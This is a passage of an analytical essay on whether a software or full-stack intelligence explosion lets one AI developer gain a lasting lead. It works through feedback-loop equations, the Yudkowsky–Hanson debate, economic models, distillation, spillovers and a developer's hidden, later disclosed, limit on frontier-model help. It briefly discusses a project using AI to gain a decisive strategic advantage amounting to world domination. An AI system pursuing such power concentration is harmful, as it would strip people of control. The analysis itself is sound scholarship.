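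Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also warn that a software intelligence explosion could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or nations. Those companies might focus on automating their own research instead of selling AI widely, so progress could speed up a great deal before most of the world knew.

A company that needs only its own chips and its own AI researchers doesn't have to bargain with anyone, whereas a company that needs new factories has to deal with suppliers and governments that can refuse or raise their prices. This is a good argument that more parties have bargaining power when the loop includes factories, but it doesn't show that several AI developers stay competitive. Every supplier in a long chain could sell mainly to the same developer, and power might also gather at a bottleneck, such as the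 company that makes an essential machine.

The time each trip round the loop takes seems to matter more for competition than the number of industries involved. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and each trip doubles capability. If a trip takes three months, the follower is two trips behind and the leader is four times as capable. If a trip takes three years, the follower is only a sixth of a trip behind and the leader is about 12% more capable. A full-stack explosion could therefore keep rivals close together because it is slow. By the same reasoning, a software explosion would open a wide gap only if the follower couldn't learn the leader's methods. Several developers already have comparable numbers of chips, so a follower that learned those methods could put them to use.

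The types can also follow one another. In a scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call bumpy, a software explosion stalls after raising effective compute about a thousandfold, and slower explosions involving chips come later. The developer leading at the end of the software phase might lose its advantage during the years it takes to build factories. Or it might sell the best AI at a high price, use the money to reserve most of the new chips, and use its own AI to design the next ones. Dozens of companies in many countries would then take part in a full-stack explosion, but most of the resulting computing power would go to that developer.

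## What is the strongest case that one developer pulls away?

A developer that is three months ahead of its rivals today has only a small advantage. The strongest case that it could turn this into a lasting one has four premises:

1. One developer has a lead in AI that can do AI research.
2. Its feedback loops have a combined strength above 1, so its progress keeps accelerating.
3. It can keep most of the resulting gains to itself.
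4. No outside input, such as chips or electricity, stops it before the lead is large enough to be decisive.

If all four hold, the capability gap grows until rivals can't close it by their own efforts. Revenue and better chips can add to the acceleration from research and help push the total past 1. But rivals will accelerate too if the leader's methods leak immediately, and they will have time to catch up if the leader runs out of chips.

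### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this case in 2008, in a debate with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expected AI to improve enormously within weeks or hours, in one project rather than across the economy. He reasoned that a process that improves itself either dies out, because each improvement leads to a smaller one, or runs away, because each leads to a larger one. Gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought would be a remarkable coincidence. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where a reaction only just strong enough to sustain itself still doubled every couple of minutes.

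Gradual AI improvement requires less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky thought, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce faster, steady progress while developers keep adding staff and chips.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky examined how large the returns are from using intelligence to improve intelligence. He drew partly on human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but people can do far more than three times as much with them, so the returns to better thinking need not fall quickly. This supports the premise that the feedback loop is strong, but it has little bearing on whether one project would get all the benefit, the main point Hanson disputed. Hanson expected the advances to come from many places and to spread through trade and copying.

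In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a faster transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence makes it more likely that one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for the project "to achieve complete world domination". Two projects are unlikely to be making the transition at the same time if it takes minutes, hours or days, but several probably will be if it takes decades. Bostrom thought that a transition of months or years could produce either outcome. This middle case matters most here because leads in AI also tend to be measured in months.

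Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the argument to countries in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most capable models. He saw a possibility that, because AI can help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Export controls would limit China's access to chips but not that of the large American developers, so his argument supports a lasting lead for a group of countries better than one for a single company.

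### What acceleration does to a three-month lead

Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, three months later. The gap between them is then the progress the leader made in the last three months. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose progress accelerates according to

dA/dt = kA²

where *A* is capability and *k* is a constant. This is a loop with a strength of 2, in which a doubling of capability makes improvements arrive four times as fast. Capability is then inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. When the leader has *r* months left, the follower has *r* + 3, so the leader is (*r* + 3)/*r* times as capable.

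| Months until the leader's asymptote | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times |

The follower also accelerates and stays exactly three months behind. The gap widens only because three months brings more and more progress. A year before the asymptote, the gap is barely larger than it would be under steady yearly doubling.

In practice, the ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's can't grow without limit, because each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time. If progress speeds up only until capability doubles every month, a developer with a three-month lead ends up eight times as capable as its rival.

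A wide gap can also open when the loop's strength is below 1. While outside inputs keep growing, such a loop still multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − strength). If capability would double every year without the loop, a three-month lead has the following effects.

| Strength of the loop | Speed-up | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.41 times |
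| 0.75 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 5.7 times |

METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress corresponds to the second row. In all these cases the gap eventually stops widening, and it would keep growing only if the loop's strength were above 1. But at 0.9 the gap is larger than the accelerating leader's a month before its asymptote, so a loop slightly too weak to sustain itself is not in itself a reason to worry less about concentrated power.

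If *A* stands for effective compute, the research loop's calibration makes a fourfold gap worth about 9 ECI points, a little more than half the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Customers would notice that difference, but it is far too small to let one developer dominate the world. Nobody has shown how large a gap would have to be before rivals could no longer respond.

Both tables assume that the follower gets the same help from its own AI three months after the leader does. If the follower has too few chips to run as many AI researchers, the lead grows. A leader that progresses twice as fast as its follower adds 12 months to its lead every year. The lead shrinks if the follower can learn from the leader, so the argument depends heavily on what the leader can keep secret.

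### Keeping the best model inside

A developer's simplest way to keep the gains to itself is not to release the model that produces them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

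Opinion was more divided on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company. The sample was also far from random, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many held each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or referrals from other participants.

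Twelve participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason not to release a model that is good at AI research, since rivals could use it for their own research. Ten mentioned the shortage of compute, because a chip that is serving customers can't also run experiments. One of those ten suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. Few customers would pay ten times the cost of the compute, so a developer that believed this estimate would have good reason to keep the model for its own research.

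The most common reason for expecting public release was money, which ten participants mentioned. A startup founder said that people overestimate the chance of secrecy because "holding a model back is expensive" and the companies have to show investors growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven thought governments might intervene, and one expected the FBI to raid a company that tried to keep such a system to itself.

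The need for revenue is a serious problem for the argument because it makes two of the premises conflict. By the available estimates, the research loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, and the total passes 1 only when revenue is included. A developer that sold nothing would keep more of its gains but would probably have a weaker loop. To pull away, a developer therefore needs a way to sell AI without helping its rivals. One participant described a compromise in which a company trains a very capable model, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train cheaper models that it sells.

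A developer that plans to release everything still has each new model to itself for a while. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and refinement before it released GPT-4, and METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three finished models that the company had not yet released. Six months of exclusive use gives a developer's own researchers a model about 1.4 times as capable as the best one it sells if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. At that pace, long safety tests would widen the gap as much as deliberate secrecy, unless the developer stopped using the model for research during the tests.

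### Selling to everyone except rivals

Anthropic tried something more selective in June 2026, releasing a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. One safeguard limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining software, connecting large numbers of machines for a training run, or designing AI chips.

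At first, users couldn't see this limit. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's original wording and objects to a model that would silently give worse answers. Fable 5 would still have replied to the affected requests, but Anthropic would have made it less effective by changing the prompt or adjusting the model itself. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After heavy criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible and openly switch flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

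Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives safety as the reason. Anthropic worries about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argues that the safeguard avoids helping the developers most willing to break that rule. Fable 5 also came with a safeguard against distillation.

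Whatever its motive, Anthropic loses almost no sales by blocking 0.03% of traffic, so it can keep earning money for chips while denying rivals its best model for some of the work that would help them most.

The safeguard is a weak barrier, though. Anthropic designed it to be narrow and expects it to leave the vast majority of AI research and development unaffected, so a rival could still use Fable 5 for much of its work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have powerful models of their own. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at AI research, so the company was not withholding anything close to an automated researcher. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, mentions safeguards only for biology and cybersecurity, but it gives these as examples, so the limit on frontier model development may still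 apply.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had the policy backwards. He wrote that anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement should stop the company with the best model from using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and power would be less concentrated. Howard himself opposes a slowdown and wants access to be as wide as possible. His conclusion about the frontier doesn't quite follow, because a rival with access to the best model could overtake the company that built it and push the frontier forward. But he is right about concentration, because a limit that applies to rivals and not to the leader can only lengthen the lead.

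A leading developer may gain more from secret methods than from limits on its products. In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by Willison, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", the company's name for discoveries that raise algorithmic efficiency. Brown said the multipliers build on one another and give Anthropic a "hard to replicate" advantage. He expects Claude to eventually find them entirely by itself, making them accumulate faster and faster.

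Brown was speaking to prospective Anthropic investors, but his arithmetic is sound, though incomplete. If a leader finds ten methods that each make training 1.5 times as efficient, together they make it about 58 times as efficient. A follower's gains multiply in the same way. If a rival learns eight of the ten methods, its training becomes about 26 times as efficient, and the leader's remaining advantage is only 2.25-fold. The leader therefore pulls away only if it finds new methods faster than rivals learn the old ones.

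### If the leader gets stuck

A limit that stops every developer at the same level lets those behind catch up. Suppose better software increases the leader's effective compute about a thousandfold in six months, and then a chip shortage stops the growth. A follower on the same path three months later falls 32-fold behind. The gap stays that wide for three months, then closes over the next three as the follower reaches the same limit.

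Such a lead matters in the long run only if the leader uses it to gain something that lasts longer, such as most of the next chips. In Bostrom's version, the leader could use its advantage to stop its rivals altogether. A limit that stops only the follower, such as the export controls that Amodei supports, would make the gap last longer.

AI may also help a leader get around some chip shortages. Brown says that Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, work that used to take dozens of engineers several months for a new type of chip. A developer that can use almost any chip is less exposed to a shortage of one kind, although it still has to outbid other buyers when all kinds are scarce.

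### A widening gap without an intelligence explosion

Ordinary economic growth could also make a lead last. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models competition between a leading and a following bloc, each of which could be a single country. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, and that people can deploy it reliably and keep it under control. Such AI would be much more capable than today's.

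Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in technology (*x*), in how widely the economy uses AI (*z*), in hardware (*h*) and in income (*y*). He measures each one as a logarithm, so zero means equality and 1 means that the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, if hardware is plentiful, the advantages change each year according to

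- change in *x* = λ_x·*x* + β·*z*
- change in *z* = ρ·*x* + λ_z·*z*
- change in *h* = μ·*y* + λ_h·*h*

The λ terms describe how each advantage changes by itself. If λ_x is negative, the follower learns from the leader and the technology gap shrinks. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If λ_x is positive, better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than the follower can catch up, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the advantages. A bloc learns from wider use how to improve its technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

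Even when the gaps in technology and use would each shrink if left alone, they can keep each other growing. With plentiful hardware, this happens if

β·ρ > λ_x·λ_z

If each gap would shrink by 15% a year on its own, the right-hand side is 0.0225, so values of β and ρ just over 0.15 are enough for the lead to grow. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

If hardware is scarce, wider use is possible only as fast as the leader can add hardware, and the condition becomes

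β·μ > λ_x·(λ_h + μ)

With λ_x at −0.15, λ_h at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β now has to exceed 0.45. A hardware shortage makes it harder for the lead to grow, but doesn't rule it out, because the richer bloc can buy more hardware and learn more from using it.

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four main scenarios, all of which begin with the same six-month head start.

| Scenario | λ_x | β | ρ | μ | Result over 20 years |
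|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | A limited gap persists |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | The gap becomes extreme |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | The gap becomes extreme |

In the stable-gap scenario, β·ρ is 0.08, well above the 0.0225 needed for the lead to grow when hardware is plentiful, so only the hardware shortage keeps the lead from growing.

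### What the simulations support

To cover the uncertainty, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, conditions favoured the follower catching up. λ_x was positive in 96% of the simulations that produced the hundredfold gap.

These shares depend on the ranges he chose. He drew λ_x evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs included self-improving AI from the start. Combining that fraction with his published totals gives a rough comparison.

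| Outcome | With self-improvement (about 2,500 runs) | Without it (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | None | About 56% |
| The gap tends to widen, but stays below 100-fold | About 22% | About 38% |
| The gap reaches 100-fold | About 78% | About 5% |

In the model, economic feedback can produce an extreme gap without an intelligence explosion, but rarely does so within 20 years. In runs where the gap tended to widen without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Of the 82 extreme cases without self-improvement, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. On their own, flywheels usually ran into a hardware shortage before they could produce such a gap.

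Even the 5% may be too high. Sytsma let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because he found no evidence to narrow them down. The little evidence from AI companies suggests that more users are not a reliable advantage.

The self-improvement results have a different weakness. Sytsma bases the upper limit for λ_x on Eth and Davidson's work, assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. That quarter is a guess, and how much of its gains a leader can keep is the question in dispute. By his calculation, the technology gap would then grow by about 0.5 a year on his logarithmic scale. But in the equation, λ_x multiplies the existing gap, so the gap grows faster as it widens. At the upper limit, the equation matches his figure of 0.5 only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. Beyond that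 point, it makes the lead grow faster than his estimate supports.

The length of the head start made little difference to whether a gap tended to widen. The follower tended to catch up in about a fifth of the runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. When investment responded quickly, a longer head start did raise the share of hundredfold gaps, from 46% to 62%. This makes the premise that one developer has a lead easier to meet, because even a small lead would be enough. But this result also follows from the simplifying assumption that the follower doesn't try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, a gap that would otherwise grow forever might stop at some very large size.

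He is also inconsistent about how permanent such a lead would be. In the preface he describes falling behind as "essentially permanent", but in the conclusion he writes that rivals could in principle still contest the lead. His tests support the second view, at least for leads without self-improvement. In them, the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich, using measures that slow the leader's technology and restrict its hardware. The strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Both figures assume that a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could still impose such measures.

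The results don't carry over directly to companies. Rival developers in the same country share suppliers, customers and a labour market, so technology gaps between them probably shrink faster than gaps between blocs. On the other hand, companies can reinvest far more of their income. Sytsma's values for μ correspond to spending between 0.3% and 10% of a bloc's economic output on AI hardware, whereas Anthropic spent nearly 60% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The hardware route could therefore be much stronger for a company that leads in sales. But a company with lower sales can keep buying chips as long as investors will pay for them, while the follower in Sytsma's model has no outside funding.

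## What allows rivals to keep up?

A follower can buy chips with outside funding, but it also has to know how to use them well. The leader discovers much of that knowledge first, so whether it widens its lead depends on how fast its rivals learn what it knows.

### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson argued in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that rivals usually learn fast enough to keep up. One of his posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), describes an imaginary company called UberTool. The company improves a set of tools, uses them to make further improvements, and keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

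Hanson thinks the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and working hypertext. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

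Rivals can keep up more easily when progress comes from many small innovations, because luck then matters less. If a developer makes about 100 small discoveries a year at random times, chance typically moves the total up or down by about 10%, and equally funded rivals stay close together. If it makes one large discovery a year on average, it has a 37% chance of making none in a given year and a 26% chance of making two or more. Hanson calls progress that depends on a few large discoveries "lumpy", and he doesn't think AI research is lumpier than other research.

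About ten years after the debate, Hanson proposed using citations to test whether machine learning advances in unusually large steps. Citations follow nearly the same distribution in most research fields once you divide each paper's count by its field's average. If machine learning's steps were unusually large, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations, and he expected that they wouldn't. The test is weak because, as he later acknowledged, citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, in which case a field full of huge advances would look like any other.

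Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This DeepMind program learned the board game Go without human games and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied them. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big ones happen. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson makes a broader historical argument in *Foom Debate, Again*. He argues that the three events that did most to speed up growth, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, all came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that the gains were more evenly spread each time. He offers this only as a weak starting point, which seems right, because there are just three cases and the most recent still left much of the world far behind for more than a century.

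The two men also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky expected systems with different designs to store their knowledge in incompatible forms, so relearning something would be easier than trading for it. Hanson expected designs to converge on common standards, as they do in most technologies. Hanson's prediction has been more accurate so far. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the Transformer, a design Google published in 2017, and one company's model can learn from the written answers of another's.

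But Hanson's conclusion depends mostly on innovations being shared, not on their being small. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), was among the largest single advances in AI, yet several rivals had their own versions within months. Many small tricks can be harder to copy than one famous idea, because outsiders may not know that the tricks exist. Anthropic's "compute multipliers" could be an example. So even if Hanson is right that most innovations are small, a leader could still build up a large advantage from them.

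### Improvement without a self

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI can speed up AI research without any single system redesigning itself. This research consists of many tasks, such as searching for better model designs, adjusting training settings and testing the results. Specialised tools can take over these tasks one at a time, and each tool speeds up the development of the next. Drexler calls this improvement "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents", and he expects people to keep guiding it.

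If AI development breaks up into separate services, different companies can supply them and rivals can buy from the same suppliers. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) connects this with what economists know about why firms grow. A company tends to do a job itself when it needs close coordination with the company's main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise the company does better to buy the service. Hanson compares the fear that one AI system will do everything to Marx and Engels's prediction that each industry would end up with one monopolist.

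One critic he quotes, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, agrees that separate services will probably come first. But Shah expects a single agent to do better at most tasks once someone can build one, because systems trained as a whole have beaten carefully structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Products have mostly developed as Shah expected. One general model now translates, writes code and searches the web, tasks that Drexler would have given to separate services.

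AI research still looks more like Drexler's description, with people, test software and large numbers of agents doing parts of the work. At Anthropic or OpenAI, though, much of this work happens inside one company. Drexler also points out that a developer can gain a decisive advantage by pooling information from everything it has deployed, as when self-driving cars learn from millions of miles of driving a day. His account therefore gives good reason to expect many feedback paths, but much less reason to expect many winners.

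### How knowledge reaches followers

Most ways of catching up also help the leader, so a follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader. Epoch AI makes this the main test in its essay on developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined. A new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

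Published research rarely allows rivals to keep up, because the largest developers follow the academic literature closely and can use it too. DeepSeek, with far less compute than OpenAI, found a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and its larger competitors could use both. Some published methods favour developers with more chips. The Transformer, for example, saves a larger proportion of compute as training runs grow.

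A leader can stop publishing and still read what others publish. Economists find that companies benefit from each other's research. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. That benefit is far too small to replace nine-tenths of a company's chips.

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, including which promising ideas failed. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French developer. Researchers also move from smaller developers to the leaders, which can pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the leaders' pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Job changes probably do more to help the top few developers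 keep up with each other than to help others catch up with them.

Rivals can sometimes keep up just because they've learned that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

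Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. It also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delay was longer. To prevent this kind of imitation, a leading company would have to hide the result as well as the method, which is hard to do while selling the product.

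### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation comes closest to passing Epoch AI's test, because a weaker model has more to learn from a stronger one than the other way round. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. The best public evidence on how well distillation works comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in several sizes.

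| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Broader mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A developer would have needed roughly hundreds of times more compute to reach these MATH scores by ordinary training, but only several times more to reach the GPQA scores. Relying on one test can therefore be misleading. A small model can learn a narrow skill with little compute, but it doesn't have room for broad knowledge.

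Broader comparisons also suggest several-fold savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of its training recipe. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini just 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test recall of facts. These figures measure different kinds of savings, so averaging them would not give a meaningful estimate. If distillation cuts the compute a rival needs by a factor of four, a tenfold compute disadvantage effectively becomes 2.5-fold.

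The leader can make distillation harder by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts, or by hiding the model's reasoning and showing only its answers. Neither measure fully prevents distillation, because answers that are useful to users are also useful as training data.

### Models and chips that anyone can get

An open-weight model saves a follower even more work. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the model, study it or continue training it. A leader can keep its weights private, but it can't stop a competitor from publishing its own. After DeepSeek released R1 openly, several Chinese developers did the same with their models, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed.

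Rivals could lose this help, since it depends on somebody paying to develop a good model and then giving it away. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next one closed, at least at first. Stealing a leader's weights would help rivals in the same way, and could happen even if every company kept its models closed.

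Shared hardware suppliers spread one developer's gains to its rivals. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed dependence on outside inputs among the things that keep competitors close, because the winner's suppliers also benefit from its success. A chip company that earns more from Anthropic can spend more on its next chip, and OpenAI can buy that chip too. Developers can limit this effect by designing their own chips or reserving capacity years ahead, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

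American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips, though developers partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much over two to three years. It is less certain about the longer run, when China may make better chips of its own.

Epoch AI guesses that these channels together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It adds that the leaders can use more of the best AI in their own research, which could widen their lead even if the difference in chips stayed the same.

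Those doubts apply to developers with a tenth of the compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI all had compute within a factor of three of one another. Even much smaller leaks could therefore keep them level. This fits well with Lambert's description in Interconnects of two or maybe three companies consolidating into an oligopoly. Knowledge may spread easily enough to prevent a single winner but still do little to help developers without the chips.

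### Hiring the leader's model

Recursive self-improvement gives followers another opportunity, which is to use the leader's models for their own research. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on each of three generations of models, and each generation does much of the research for the next. A rival that never built anything comparable can subscribe to the third model and use it to help develop a fourth. The rival pays only for the subscription, although the leader spent $30 billion to reach that point. In most industries, a company can sell its product without also selling its research capacity, but an AI developer's best product may also be its best means of doing research.

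The rival doesn't get everything the leader has. It can query the leader's model but can't access the weights to train it further, so it needs a decent model of its own to start from. The leader's unpublished methods and records of failed experiments also stay private unless the model's answers reveal them. Even with excellent research help from the model, the rival must repeat much of the leader's work, and each training run still takes months.

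A leader may refuse to sell its best model, or may restrict its use in AI research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It could also sell what the model produces, such as finished software or a drug candidate, without giving anyone direct access. Withholding works well if the leader is already far ahead or its closest rivals also withhold. Otherwise, a follower can use the best model that another developer will sell. If OpenAI withholds a model and Google sells one that is two months behind, the follower can buy access to Google's, and Google gets the revenue.

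Withholding also reduces the leader's revenue, which strengthens its own feedback loop. With engineers at one-third of research effort and a return to research of 1, the research loop contributed only 0.19. If 60% of the apparent link between capability and spending on compute is real, sales raise the total to about 1.2. A developer that sold nothing would have only the 0.19 from research and would depend on investors to fund every new chip.

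Real developers would keep selling older or weaker models, so they would lose only part of this.

### When a small gap grows

In 2008 Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of things that keep competitors close and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He put most of his attention there and on cumulative advantage. A simple equation can set his factor against Hanson's leaks. It needs four quantities:

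- *D* is the gap between the leader and the follower, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their capabilities.
- *E* is the total loop strength, as Cunningham and colleagues define it.
- *γ* (gamma) is the yearly growth of capability on the same logarithmic scale, so threefold growth is ln 3, or about 1.1.
- *σ* (sigma) is the rate at which spillovers close the gap. At a rate of 0.7 a year, they would halve it in about a year if nothing else changed.

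If both developers have the same chips and staff, then for a small gap

yearly change in *D* = (*E* − 1)·*γ*·*D* − *σ*·*D*

The first part is the advantage of being ahead. With *E* at 1.2, a leader that is 10% more capable improves about 2% faster, for example by 51% a year when the follower improves by 50%. The gap widens only if

(*E* − 1)·*γ* > *σ*

With no spillovers, this is the earlier case of the constant three-month lead. The difference between the two sides also corresponds to Sytsma's λ_x, which he holds constant through each simulation but which rises here as progress speeds up.

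To stop a small gap from widening, spillovers have to halve it within the following times.

| Growth in capability | With a loop strength of 1.2 | With a loop strength of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Thirtyfold a year | 1 year | 5 months |
| Ten times the first row's speed | 3.8 months | 1.5 months |

These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *σ* and *E* may well be below 1, but they show how much depends on speed. Rivals that take a year to learn half of what separates them from the leader could easily keep up in the first row, would barely keep up in the second if the loop strength is 1.2, and would keep falling further behind in the third. In the third row, a three-month training run already uses up most of the time available.

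That assumes copying stays at today's speed while discovery gets ten times faster, but copying might speed up too. A follower's own AI could read papers, test guesses about the leader's methods and write the training software. If *σ* rises in proportion to *γ*, the outcome depends only on *E*. I don't see why AI should be much worse at reproducing a known result than at finding a new one, but the leader's AI could also become better at hiding things.

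Using the leader's model changes the result more than faster copying does. In the earlier example of Jones's equation, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4, which gave the loop a strength of 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. The 0.6 comes from having better AI researchers. If the follower can run the leader's latest model at the same cost as the leader, both have the same researchers and the leader loses that advantage. The remaining 0.4 helps the follower, which still has easier discoveries to make. With threefold yearly growth, the gap then halves in about 19 months, although the loop is strong enough for the leader to keep accelerating.

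### Weak loops and unequal chips

When *E* is below 1, the left side of the condition is negative and a gap closes without any spillovers. The follower's next improvements are easier to find than the leader's, and the leader's better AI doesn't make up for that. This is probably the case if the research loop is as weak as the estimates suggest and developers get little extra from sales.

The gap closes completely only if the leader and follower have equal outside inputs. Suppose the leader has enough extra chips and staff to improve twice as fast as the follower would at the same level of capability. With *E* at 0.5 and no spillovers, the leader ends up four times as capable as the follower and stays there. If capability grows threefold a year and spillovers would halve the gap in a year, the leader ends up only about 1.7 times as capable. So a company with more money can stay ahead indefinitely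 even when its feedback loop is weak.

Spillovers between developers can also strengthen the feedback loop. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to several developers that learn from one another by watching competitors, recruiting from the same labour market, reusing software or working with the same models. In his model, a field can sustain its own acceleration even when no single developer could do so alone.

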